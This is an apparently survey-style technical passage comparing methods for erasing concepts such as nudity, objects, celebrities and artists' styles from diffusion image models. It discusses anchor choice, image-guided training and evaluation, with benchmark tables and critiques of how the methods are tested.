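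### Why the anchor is a mixture of words

Testing every word in a vocabulary at every training step would take too long. AGE instead gives each candidate word $i$ a score $\pi_i$ and turns the scores into weights with a function known as Gumbel-Softmax:

$$g_i=\frac{\exp\big((\pi_i+n_i)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\pi_j+n_j)/\gamma\big)}$$

The $n_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, which occasionally let a lower-scoring word receive the largest weight. The anchor is the average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by $g_i$. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the algorithm can improve the scores by following a gradient, which it could not do if it had to choose a single word.

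The temperature $\gamma$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without the noise, two words with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 get weights of 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 1, and weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at 0.1, the value that Bui and colleagues use. So a low temperature produces an anchor made up of a few main words.

To save computation, AGE considers only the 100 words whose embeddings are closest to the target's, and all of them start with equal scores. Each training step picks one target concept and retrieves that target's latest scores. It moves the scores one step up the gradient of the loss, then moves the model's weights one step down. Keeping separate scores for each target lets a single training run erase several concepts with different anchors.

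Mixing two embeddings does not always produce an image that mixes the two concepts. Bui and colleagues blended "English springer" with other words in growing proportions. The images changed gradually from the dog to a church or a French horn, but with "Border collie" they switched abruptly when its share rose from 40% to 50%. Small changes in the scores can therefore sharply change the images the anchor produces.

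### AGE on objects, and the importance of the word list

For objects, Bui and colleagues used the ten ImageNet classes from the earlier tests of UCE. They ran four experiments, each erasing five classes at once and preserving the other five, and generated 500 pictures per class. The table shows how often a classifier's top five predictions left out an erased class and how often they included a preserved one. Adversarial Preservation is an earlier method from the same group.

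| Method | Erased classes not recognised | Preserved classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Concept ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE erases slightly less than most of the other methods but preserves far more, within two points of the unedited model's 97.6%. Its FID on ordinary captions, 16.1, matches the unedited model's. The comparison does not show how much of this comes from better anchors, because AGE changes both the anchor and the preserved concept.

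The choice of vocabulary also helped. In this test AGE drew its candidates from the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include the ten classes in the experiment. The second term may therefore have protected some of the very classes that the classifier then looked for. Bui and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with other word lists:

| Source of candidate words | Erased classes not recognised | Preserved classes recognised |
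|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's own vocabulary | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Similar objects listed by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

With common English words, AGE erased about as well as ESD (88.9%) and preserved much more than ESD's 56.1%. With ChatGPT's list, most pictures still showed the erased classes. ChatGPT had been told to name things that resemble the target but are not the target, and for "church", AGE chose "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine" from that list. So maximising the first term does not reliably exclude synonyms, and a list full of near-synonyms will lead to weak erasure. With ImageNet names, the search began near the target and moved on to less related classes, which erased the target more thoroughly.

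Synonyms are also a problem in prompts. After erasing the same classes, Bui and colleagues prompted the models with synonyms for them. The classifier still found the erased class in 38% of AGE's images, compared with 18% for ESD, 15% for MACE and less than 1% for UCE. An anchor close to the target preserves what the model generates for related words, including other names for the target, so AGE's better preservation is partly a trade-off against erasing synonyms.

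The trade-off changed again when they erased 25 classes at once and tested 75 others. With ImageNet names, AGE kept the other classes recognisable in 91.8% of pictures, against 72.1% for ESD, but it also left the erased classes recognisable in 34%, against 22% for ESD. With common English words the figures were 73.9% and 20%, both only slightly better than ESD's.

### AGE on nudity and artists' styles

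For nudity, Bui and colleagues again used the 4,703 inappropriate prompts. A detector found exposed body parts in 1.53% of AGE's images and 1.70% of Adversarial Preservation's, a difference of about eight images. At a more sensitive setting, it found them in more of AGE's images (5.06%) than Adversarial Preservation's (3.64%). AGE had the best FID on ordinary captions, 14.20 against 15.52, so its advantage for nudity is more in image quality than in removal.

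Anchors found during the search included "model", "drawing" and "toy". Bui and colleagues point out that these words are related to nudity, but more closely to feet than to breasts and genitalia, which may be why AGE's images kept more bare feet than other methods' did. But none of these words implies clothing. A model or a drawing can be nude, and the loss does not distinguish safe concepts from unsafe ones. The detector's results suggest that this caused little harm here, but a person would probably have chosen an anchor that mentions clothes.

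The style experiment covered five names, including the painters Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. AGE lowered the CLIP score for the erased style to 22.44 and kept the score for the others at 30.45. Adversarial Preservation erased more (21.57) and preserved slightly less (30.13). MACE preserved the most (31.52) but left the erased style's score at 27.96. These differences are small compared with the spread of scores within each method. ChatGPT's list worked better than the common English words for styles, but worse for objects.

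### How SELECT filters its candidates

SELECT chooses anchors separately from the editing, so it can supply them to any erasure method that accepts anchors. Zhang and colleagues first have a large language model, DeepSeek, propose "sibling exclusive" concepts, which performed best of the five kinds of anchor they compared. They instruct the model to propose concepts as specific as the target and to avoid synonyms, subtypes and broader terms, giving "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as examples for "cat".

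The next step removes candidates that share too many of the target's usual associations. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that an erased concept can return through its context: after an edit that removed blood, a prompt containing "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodlike stains. To measure such associations, they use BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. It completes sentences such as "A key visual cue of blood is ___", and SELECT records the probability of each word on a list of things linked with the target. The overlap score for a candidate $a$ is

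$$U(a)=\frac{\sum_w p(w\mid a)}{\sum_w p(w\mid c_e)}$$

where the sums cover the words most strongly associated with the target. A value near 1 means that the candidate evokes them about as strongly as the target does. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

It then ranks the survivors by how naturally they fit into prompts written for the target. The measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a text. If $p$ is a prompt containing the target and $p^a$ the same prompt with the candidate in its place, the coherence score is

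$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(p^a)}$$

Suppose "a cat asleep on a sofa" has a perplexity of 40. If replacing "cat" with "dog" also gives a perplexity of 40, and replacing it with "elephant" gives 80, then "dog" scores 1 and "elephant" scores 0.5. The candidate with the highest average score over the prompt set $P$ becomes the anchor, and the next best go onto a list of concepts the editor must preserve.

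The coherence score is the only part of either method that considers the rest of the prompt. In a test with corgis, anchors with higher scores also left more of the surrounding scene intact, which is useful for consistency. However, a fluent sentence is weak evidence that the scene will stay the same, because "a dog asleep on a sofa" can describe many different sofas and SELECT doesn't compare images when it chooses an anchor.

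Most of the chosen anchors are unsurprising, such as "sheep" for "pig", "excavator" for "garbage truck", "pumpkin" for "watermelon" and "Batman" for "Spider-Man". SELECT chose "dog" for "cat" and "cat" for "dog". This works when the two concepts are edited separately, but editing them together would swap the animals. SELECT therefore rejects candidates that conflict with another target.

SELECT leaves the anchor off the preserved list. In the two-number illustration of the closed-form edit, the edit could damage a concept even when that concept was the anchor. If the same happens in a real model, erasing cats could degrade the model's images of dogs, the concept that replaces them. AGE guards against this with its second term.

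### SELECT on objects

Zhang and colleagues tested SELECT on nine objects with SPEED, the closed-form editor from their earlier experiments, and generated 200 pictures for each test concept. The table gives average recognition rates after erasure. The general anchors were words such as "sky" and "ground".

| Anchor | Target | Synonyms of target | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
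| Empty prompt | 45.94% | 49.48% | 91.36% | 94.56% |
| General | 35.61% | 44.07% | 91.62% | 94.64% |
| SELECT | 0.50% | 7.63% | 92.53% | 96.98% |

The drop to 0.50% is large, and SELECT also removed most of the synonyms, although synonyms for "garbage truck" still produced one in 22% of pictures. But "sky" and "ground" are not parent categories of a cat or a banana, so the experiment shows only that a sibling works better than an arbitrary background word. It doesn't show how well "animal" or "fruit" would have worked.

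The runs also differed in which concepts they were set to preserve. When SELECT erased cats, its list contained raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves, while the runs with fixed anchors listed pianos, keyboards, toasters, microphones and projectors. This difference probably doesn't explain the stronger erasure, since protecting the target's close relatives should make the target harder to remove, but it could easily explain the slightly better results for neighbours. Zhang and colleagues use only sample pictures to show the anchor's effect without the preserved list.

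### SELECT on celebrities, nudity and styles

The celebrity experiment gives a fairer comparison because every run used the same list of 100 people to preserve while erasing 100 others. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of erased celebrities that a detector no longer recognises and the share of preserved celebrities that it still recognises.

| Editor | Anchor | Erased, still recognised | Preserved, recognised | Overall score |
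|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | "a person" | 24.2% | 89.3% | 81.99 |
| SPEED | SELECT | 12.7% | 88.7% | 87.99 |
| MACE | "a person" | 2.49% | 79.02% | 87.30 |
| MACE | SELECT | 1.57% | 76.88% | 86.33 |

How much a carefully chosen anchor helps depends on how well the editor works with a plain one. With SPEED, SELECT halves the number of failures and has almost no drawback. With MACE, the overall score falls slightly, from 87.30 to 86.33. MACE already erased nearly everyone with the plain anchor "a person", so a better anchor could gain less than one percentage point, and the two-point loss among the preserved celebrities outweighed that gain.

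These anchors also have a more basic problem, which the scores do not measure. A sibling of a celebrity is another celebrity, so someone who asks for an erased person may get a picture of a different real person. The anchors include Danny DeVito and Greta Thunberg. If the edit is meant to protect people from having their likeness used, "a person" is the better anchor even where it scores lower. Lupita Nyong'o is the anchor for more than a dozen people, which suggests that the text filters tend to select the same few names.

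For nudity, Zhang and colleagues defined the siblings by hand: work clothes that fully cover the body in place of nudity, and an ordinary occupation in place of sexual activity. The language model's candidates included a firefighter, a beekeeper and a scuba diver in a full wetsuit. Compared with the anchor "a person wearing clothes", using a gardener in overalls and a gardener planting flowers in a park as anchors reduced detections of body parts from 75 to 15 with SPEED and from 80 to 33 with MACE. But ordinary images got worse, with FID rising from 25.77 to 31.55 with SPEED and from 9.20 to 14.28 with MACE.

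The results for artists' styles followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Compared with the anchor "art", SELECT lowered the CLIP score for the erased styles from 26.93 to 25.70 with SPEED and from 22.47 to 21.82 with MACE. The scores for preserved styles also fell a little, and the FID rose with both editors. For nudity and styles, then, SELECT erases more strongly but does more damage to other content, and that damage is easier to justify when erasing nudity than when erasing a style.

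### A rule based on parent categories

A much simpler way to automate the choice is to always use the target's parent category. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, follow this rule when they erase concepts from Flux, a newer image model. They replace "church" with "building", "banana" with "fruit" and "Siamese cat" with "cat". When no broader term comes to mind, they use a similar but clearly distinct concept. For nudity they use "dressed", and for every artist they shorten "a painting by [artist]" to "a painting". They also report comparable results when a language model generates the anchors without human help.

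The rule seems to conflict with the finding of Bui and colleagues that general terms are mediocre anchors. The two methods use the anchor differently, however. AGE and concept ablation train the model to treat the target as if it were the anchor. Differential Vector Erasure leaves the weights alone and, during generation, computes the difference between the model's predictions for the two concepts:

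$$\Delta v=v(z_t,t,c_a)-v(z_t,t,c_e)$$

Stable Diffusion predicts noise, whereas Flux predicts a velocity $v$, the direction the latent should move to become a finished picture. The method shifts the user's picture along $\Delta v$ only when the picture is heading far enough in the opposite direction. The subtraction that gives $\Delta v$ should largely cancel what a church shares with other buildings and leave what is particular to churches. A parent category makes a good anchor because it shares a lot with the target.

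In tests on 12 kinds of object, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 3.3% of pictures and the other objects in 86.3%. Concept ablation, adapted to the same model, scored 4.2% and 81.6%. With 20 pictures per object, the difference in erasure is about two pictures out of 240. The rule for choosing anchors also leaves room for judgement. The anchor for "parachute" was "cloth", which is a material and not a category of equipment, and going from "church" to "building" broadens the concept much more than going from "golf ball" to "ball".

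### Doing without a destination

Automatic anchor selection still involves guesswork. AGE requires the user to pick a word list, and a poor choice lowered erasure from 93.5% to 41.8%. SELECT requires the user to define what counts as a sibling, and Zhang and colleagues needed different definitions for objects, celebrities, styles and nudity. A parent category depends on how a person or language model classifies concepts. If every method depends on such a choice, one might ask whether erasure needs an anchor.

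ANT, a fine-tuning method from 2025, does not use a named anchor. Like ESD, it reverses the direction of classifier-free guidance, but only in the middle and late steps of generation, and it trains the model to leave the early steps unchanged. Since the early steps determine the layout, this should help preserve the original picture's composition. However, an outline formed under the target prompt may already contain part of what the edit should remove, such as the pose of a nude figure. ANT also leaves the replacement unspecified, so a user cannot request a clothed person instead.

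Farashah and colleagues take a middle course in TEA. They use safe prompts to mark a boundary that the edit should respect, but the model does not have to turn the target into what any of those prompts describes. A badly chosen prompt should do less harm this way than if it replaced the target, because it does not determine what the new picture shows. It can still put the boundary in the wrong place. For instance, if the prompts describe only people in outdoor clothing, they give little indication of which side of the boundary a swimsuit falls on.

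## Adding images to the guidance

All the anchors described so far are words or points in the text-embedding space, and a phrase such as "a person wearing clothes" leaves most of the picture unspecified. An example image shows a particular garment, pose and lighting, but also many details that nobody meant to specify. A method that learns from images therefore has to separate the concept from everything else in the frame.

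### How an image enters a text-conditioned model

Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers expect vectors from a text encoder. IP-Adapter, an add-on that Ye and colleagues published in 2023, gives images their own way in. An image encoder, usually the image half of CLIP, turns a picture into an embedding, and a small projection network converts the embedding into a few vectors of the same length as the word vectors. Each cross-attention layer then computes

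$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V+\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

The first term is the ordinary text attention. In the second term, the keys $K'$ and values $V'$ are computed from the image with their own pair of matrices, while the queries $Q$ still come from the latent. The weight $\lambda$ controls the image's influence. At zero, the layer behaves exactly as it did before the image was added. As $\lambda$ rises, the generated picture follows the example image more closely and the prompt less.

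This route preserves the gist of an image but loses most of its layout. The first erasure method to use it represents a prompt with 77 vectors and an image with only four. Four vectors can convey that a picture shows a nude woman in soft light, but hardly where her left hand is. That suits a method that only has to recognise a concept, but it is a drawback if the new picture should stay consistent with the old one.

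### Images of the concept to be removed

That first method is Co-Erasing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, argue that words describe a visual concept too poorly for text-only erasure to work. They found prompts in which harmless words, such as "rhodesian" and "birth", led the model to generate exposed body parts. When they gave ESD a longer list of words for nudity, removal soon stopped improving and FID got worse.

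Their other piece of evidence is weaker. They used CLIP to compare nude images that erased models still generated with the word "nudity" and with nude images from the original model. The generated images were much more similar to the original model's images than to the word. But CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so an image usually scores higher with another image than with a text, even one that describes it well.

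Co-Erasing keeps ESD's training goal and adds an image to the condition:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,c_{img},t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_e,c_{img},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

Here $c_{img}$ is the embedding of a picture of the target concept. Li and colleagues add the text and image terms without a separate weight, which amounts to $\lambda=1$. For nudity, the original model generates 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of nudity", and each training step uses one at random. Training updates all the U-Net's weights. The image branch is not needed after training, so the finished model takes text prompts and has the same architecture as before.

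The images give the model a more detailed target to move away from than the word does. Like ESD's, the objective does not specify what should appear in place of that target, so the images are not an anchor.

A picture of a church may also contain trees, and a nude picture usually contains a face. Without some kind of filter, training would push the model away from trees and faces too. Li and colleagues filter the image with another attention step:

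$$c_{img}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_rK_r^{T}}{\sqrt{d_r}}\right)V_r$$

The queries $Q_r$ come from the image encoder, and the keys $K_r$ and values $V_r$ come from the text encoder's output for the concept's name. In the paper's visualisations, the word "church" highlights the cross and the Gothic windows but not the trees.

The formula does not fit well with the argument for using images, because its output is a weighted average of text vectors and the image only determines the weights. If the formula is taken literally, a visual detail missing from the text vectors cannot reach the output. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training against many slightly different versions of the concept rather than from visual detail.

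The ablation for nudity shows what each part contributes. It measures attack success rate (ASR) after attack using UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for changes to each prompt that bring the erased concept back.

| Guidance | ASR before attack | ASR after attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
| Text and unfiltered images | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 |
| Filtered images only | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 |
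| Text and filtered images | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |

Even without filtering, the images add visual detail and cut the success rate of attacks by more than half. They also raise the FID by almost six points because they contain unrelated content such as trees and faces. Filtering reverses most of that increase and also improves removal. Images alone remove more nudity than text alone but do the most damage to ordinary pictures, so adding the word helps the model identify the relevant part of the image.

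The first row is not quite comparable with the others. Its percentages correspond to 29 and 108 out of 142 prompts, while those in the last row correspond to 1 and 20 out of 118, so the two rows probably come from different sets of prompts. Different prompts would not explain a drop as large as 76% to 17%, but smaller differences between methods call for some caution.

The number and source of the images also mattered. Li and colleagues tried between 1 and 200 images and found the best balance for nudity at 200. Real pornographic photographs worked much worse than images generated by the model, with an ASR of 33.90% after attack and an FID of 23.89. The paper's explanation is that generated images reflect what the model has learned about the concept, while real photographs cover a somewhat different range, so some of the training goes into content the model would not have generated.

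Adding images helps some methods more than others. On prompts from Ring-A-Bell, another attack, the share of nude pictures from ESD alone was between 42% and 52%, depending on prompt length, and adding images cut it to about 20%. MACE alone produced nude pictures for at most 4% of the prompts, so adding images could reduce the number only slightly. When the target was "dog", adding images to MACE lowered the recognition rate for dogs from 6.4% to 4.6% and raised the rate for other objects from 86.9% to 89.4%. The changes were smaller for cats, birds, fish and horses.

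### Adding images of safe alternatives

Chen, Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Bi-Erasing* that a method that only pushes the model away from an unsafe concept gives it nothing to generate instead. They report that such methods leave hollow, washed-out or incoherent areas where the concept used to be. Their method adds a second set of images that show safe alternatives.

Each training step draws one unsafe and one safe image, whose embeddings are $c_{neg}$ and $c_{pos}$. The frozen original model supplies a training target for each:

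$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{neg},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{pos},t)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{pos},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

The edited model learns to match the first target when conditioned on the unsafe image and the second when conditioned on the safe image. The negative branch is ESD with an image in place of the word. The positive target equals classifier-free guidance with a scale of $1+\omega$, so this branch makes the model respond more strongly to safe images. The negative branch has most of the weight early in training, and the positive branch gains weight later. Chen and colleagues found that this schedule worked better than any fixed ratio they tried.

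The safe images reinforce an ability the model already had, and they affect the target concept only because both branches share weights. Nothing in these equations trains the model to produce a safe picture when given an unsafe condition, so the safe images are not an anchor in the strict sense either.

The two images are also not matched. Chen and colleagues write that they sample a negative image and a "corresponding" positive one, but their algorithm draws each from its own collection and has no step that pairs them. It may draw a nude woman on a beach and a clothed man in an office. The safe images can therefore show what clothed people generally look like, but not how that woman would look in clothes on that beach.

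To limit stray content, Chen and colleagues mask the images before encoding them. A segmentation model based on CLIP marks the region that matches a word, and they replace the rest with the picture's average colour:

$$\tilde I=M\odot I+(1-M)\odot\bar c$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, $I$ is the image, and $\bar c$ is the average colour. For objects such as cats or motorcycles, the word is the object's name. For nudity, the words are "woman" and "man", so the mask removes the background, such as a beach, but keeps the face, hair and pose as well as the nudity.

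The ablation measured ASR on 500 images from five direct prompts such as "naked person".

| Components | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 48% | 18.18 |
| Text and both kinds of image | 32% | 18.92 |
| Both kinds of image, no text | 90% | 17.58 |
| Both kinds of image and masks, no text | 86% | 16.97 |
| Text, both kinds of image and masks | 18% | 18.46 |

Images and masks clearly help when text is present. Without text they remove almost nothing, and ASR stays close to the unedited model's 91%. This conflicts with Co-Erasing, where images alone removed more than text alone. Both methods stop using the image branch after training, so what the model learns from images has to change how it responds to text. The size of that change may depend on the length of training, and the positive branch may counteract the negative one.

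The runs in the table add safe and unsafe images together, so they don't isolate the effect of the safe ones. A separate experiment tested negative (unsafe) and positive (safe) guidance individually and combined. Negative guidance alone gave an ASR of 48% and an FID of 15.87, positive guidance alone gave 86% and 16.24, and the combination gave 57% and 15.48. Adding positive guidance to negative guidance therefore slightly improved general image quality but weakened removal. The gain in quality is uncertain, because the text-only run in the table has the same ASR and CLIP score as the negative-only run but an FID more than two points higher.

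Chen and colleagues also compared complete methods on the 4,703 inappropriate prompts used in earlier tests. SalUn, in the last row, retrains the weights that matter most to the concept.

| Method | Exposed body parts detected | FID | ASR before attack | ASR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 507 | 14.75 | 82.39% | 95.77% |
| ESD | 130 | 18.18 | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| Co-Erasing | 104 | 18.96 | 17.46% | 70.65% |
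| Bi-Erasing | 80 | 18.46 | 15.25% | 62.71% |
| SalUn | 29 | 33.62 | 1.41% | 11.27% |

Bi-Erasing removes more than the other two guidance methods at a similar FID, but attacks still succeed on most prompts. Co-Erasing does far worse in this comparison than in its own paper, where the same attack succeeded on 17% of prompts. Chen and colleagues say they used the officially released settings for every baseline, but they do not explain the gap. They also say that how to decide what the safe images should show is an unsolved problem. Choosing a text anchor raises a similar problem.

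### When images erase too much

*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong et al., CVPR 2026) argues that text-only methods often leave part of a concept behind, while naive image guidance risks erasing unrelated content. The damage from unfiltered images in the Co-Erasing ablation supports the claim about image guidance.

Their method, TICoE, represents the target as a continuous convex region of concept embeddings instead of a single word or picture. A region is convex if it contains every weighted average of the points in it, so a few examples can also cover the variants that lie between them. Such a region could cover the many forms of nudity without including each example's background, provided the background features fall outside it. The other component learns visual features at several levels. Li and colleagues report more precise removal and better fidelity than earlier methods, and they propose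 an evaluation that measures how usable the model remains after erasure.

Filters, masks and concept regions all try to separate the concept from the rest of a picture. An alternative is to show the model two versions of the same picture, one with the concept and one without it, so that the content they share doesn't need to be filtered out.

### Redirecting a picture to its safe edit

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on such unsafe-safe pairs. It uses the autoencoder to turn the images into latents, without an image encoder or a second attention term. A latent holds 16,384 numbers arranged by position, so it preserves the layout that four embedding vectors would lose.

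In each training step, they add noise to the latent of the unsafe picture and work out which noise prediction would lead from there to the safe one. If the model predicts noise $\hat\epsilon$, its implied estimate of the clean latent is

$$\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Setting this estimate equal to the safe latent $z_{safe}$ and solving for the noise gives the training target:

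$$\epsilon_{redir}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{safe}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z_{unsafe}-z_{safe}\big)$$

The form on the right follows from writing $z_t$ as a mixture of the unsafe latent and the true noise $\epsilon$. The difference is zero where the two pictures agree, so the target there is the noise that was added, as in ordinary training. Elsewhere, the target shifts the prediction towards the safe version. The loss is therefore lower for a clothed person on the original sofa than for a clothed person in a street, which is not the case with the objectives for text anchors.

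Unlike concept ablation, VisualErase also starts its training from pictures of the target, so the network practises correcting a half-formed one.

The size of the shift depends on the noise level. The factor in front of the difference is about 0.1 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, near the start of generation, 1 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, and about 10 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$, when the picture is almost finished. A squared loss therefore gives the late steps far more weight, although the early ones determine most of the composition.

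Xiang and colleagues use the same target in two branches, one given the unsafe picture's prompt and the other an empty prompt. They include the second branch because an edit tied to a prompt leaves the model able to complete a half-formed picture of the unsafe concept without one. They also add noise to the safe pictures and use a retention loss to keep the edited model's predictions for them close to the original model's.

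They tested the parts of the method on Van Gogh's style with TINA+, an attack from the same group. It uses no text and works backwards from a picture to the noise that would produce it.

| Losses used | ASR under TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt branch | 66.0% | 16.0 |
| Empty-prompt branch | 2.0% | 25.3 |
| Both branches | 0.0% | 22.0 |
| Both branches and retention | 0.0% | 14.7 |

The prompt branch hardly protects against a text-free attack, while the empty-prompt branch stops it almost completely. The empty-prompt branch is also the one that damages ordinary pictures, because classifier-free guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction for every image. Retention repairs most of this damage and brings the FID close to the unedited model's 14.0.

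How well erasure works also depends on which weights the training updates. When training updated only the cross-attention keys and values, the TINA+ attack still succeeded 46% of the time. Updating only self-attention reduced that to zero, which fits the earlier evidence that self-attention also helps form objects.

For Van Gogh, the complete method had no failures under ordinary prompts or any of seven attacks. The TINA+ attack succeeded at least 46% of the time against every other method compared. The training set had 100 source pictures with ten safe versions each. For Taylor Swift, 50 pairs were enough to reduce recognition from 100% to zero under ordinary prompts and from 100% to 6% under TINA+. The safe version shows an invented face, so unlike SELECT's anchors, it does not replace her with another real person.

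Results for nudity depend on the evaluator. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet, the usual detector, wrongly flagged blurred areas, male torsos and even armour. They built a stricter evaluator that combines NudeNet with a vision-language model and counts only recognisable anatomy. UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded against VisualErase under the stricter evaluator, but under NudeNet alone it succeeded in 36 of 118 cases. That rate of 30.5% is slightly worse than the 25.4% for STEREO, an earlier method that trains against adversarial prompts. Under TINA+, VisualErase does far better than STEREO with either evaluator, and the attack success rates measured with NudeNet are 19.5% for VisualErase and 97.5% for STEREO.

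The stricter evaluator produced no false positives on its 83 calibration images but missed 4 of the 19 positive ones. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using those same images, so it may be less accurate on new ones. The true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero, but the evaluator probably missed few cases.

In the nudity results, the edited model sometimes draws a blur or a censor-like texture where the body was, even though all 109 safe pictures show people in natural clothing. Even a precise visual anchor does not guarantee that the model will produce images like it. The heavy weight on late steps may contribute, because by then it is easier to blur a region than to add clothing. The evaluator counts a strong blur as a success.

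The pairs introduce unwanted content because any side effect the editing software regularly produces becomes part of the training target. For Van Gogh, all the safe versions are realistic renderings, so the model learns to replace his style with realism. The method is designed to preserve the scene, but Xiang and colleagues demonstrate this only with sample pictures. They report FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions but no SSIM or DINO similarity between the old and new versions of the same picture.

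### Using images to find the unsafe region

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, steer each picture while the model generates it, without changing the model's weights. Their method uses example images more narrowly, to help find the unsafe part of the picture, and takes the safe alternative from text.

The user prepares a pack of examples and divides the target concept into groups that Kil and colleagues call families. Sexual content has four families, each with its own anchor. "Naked body" maps to "clothed body", "sexual act" to "warm hug", "exposed breasts" to "everyday clothing" and "suggestive pose" to "confident stance". Each family also has a few example images, which the method reduces to one average CLIP embedding.

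At every step of generation, the method first checks whether the picture is heading towards the target. It compares what the user's prompt adds to the noise prediction with what the target concept would add, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t),\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big)$$

When the cosine passes a threshold, 0.6 for nudity, the correction switches on and stays on.

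The method then looks for the region to correct. It feeds the unsafe words of each family through the cross-attention layers and records how strongly each position in the picture responds to them. It does the same with the average image embeddings, and takes the stronger of the two responses at each position. If several families respond in the same place, the strongest one gets it. The result is a soft mask $M_f$ for each family $f$, and the guided noise prediction becomes

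$$\tilde\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a_f,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h_f,t)\big]$$

where $h_f$ is the average embedding of the family's unsafe words, $a_f$ that of its safe words, and $s$ the strength. The bracket is the same kind of difference between anchor and target that Differential Vector Erasure uses. The addition here is the mask, which lets one part of a picture move towards clothing while another moves towards a friendlier gesture.

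The mask only partly confines the correction to the regions that respond to the concept. It passes each response $A$, scaled between 0 and 1, through a sigmoid function of $10(A-\beta)$. For nudity, the threshold $\beta$ for the text response is 0.10, so a position with no response still gets a weight of about 0.27, and the background receives roughly a quarter of the full correction.

An image can show something that its prompt doesn't name. Kil and colleagues give the example of "a dark exchange in an alley", which contains no drug-related word but may produce an image of a drug deal. To measure how much images help, they tested 60 prompts for each of seven kinds of harmful content, switching off each kind of probe in turn. The safety rate in the table is the share of pictures that a vision-language model judged safe or only partly unsafe and still relevant.

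| Content | Words and images | Words only | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Violence | 88.3% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Shocking | 93.3% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Illegal activity | 46.7% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Harassment | 63.3% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Hate | 66.7% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Average | 73.6% | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Adding images made no difference for sexual content, where the text is already enough to locate the right region. Images helped most with self-harm and violence. Kil and colleagues also credit them with the gains on harassment, but the harassment rate was slightly higher without them. Each prompt accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so the differences for harassment and illegal activity amount to a single picture each.

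A few images seem to be enough. With one image per family, the rate for sexual content was 98.3%, and for hate it rose only from 61.7% with one image to 65.0% with eight. Unrelated content in the examples does less harm than in Co-Erasing, because the images never set the direction of the correction and at worst mark the wrong area. For the same reason, they cannot show what the replacement should look like, and the text anchor "clothed body" is as vague about that as any other.

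The method is slow, taking 14.0 seconds to generate an image on the researchers' graphics card, compared with 2.6 seconds without guidance. Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 brought the time down to 2.8 seconds and the average safety rate to 60.2%.

### Tests that reward suppression alone

Kil and colleagues also criticise the way researchers usually score erasure. A detector such as NudeNet only labels pictures as safe or unsafe, so a collapsed model that generates noise gets a perfect score. They instead use four categories: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means the picture contains no human figure. They assign the categories with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model whose labels matched those of human annotators on 82.6% of pictures, ranging from 93.0% for sexual content to 70.0% for harassment.

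The extra category changes how some methods are judged. RECE, a closed-form editor, produced no fully unsafe pictures on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but 45.6% of its pictures no longer contained a person. A conventional test would still count this as complete success. Example-based guidance produced fully unsafe pictures for 2.5% of these prompts and lost the person in only 1.3%.

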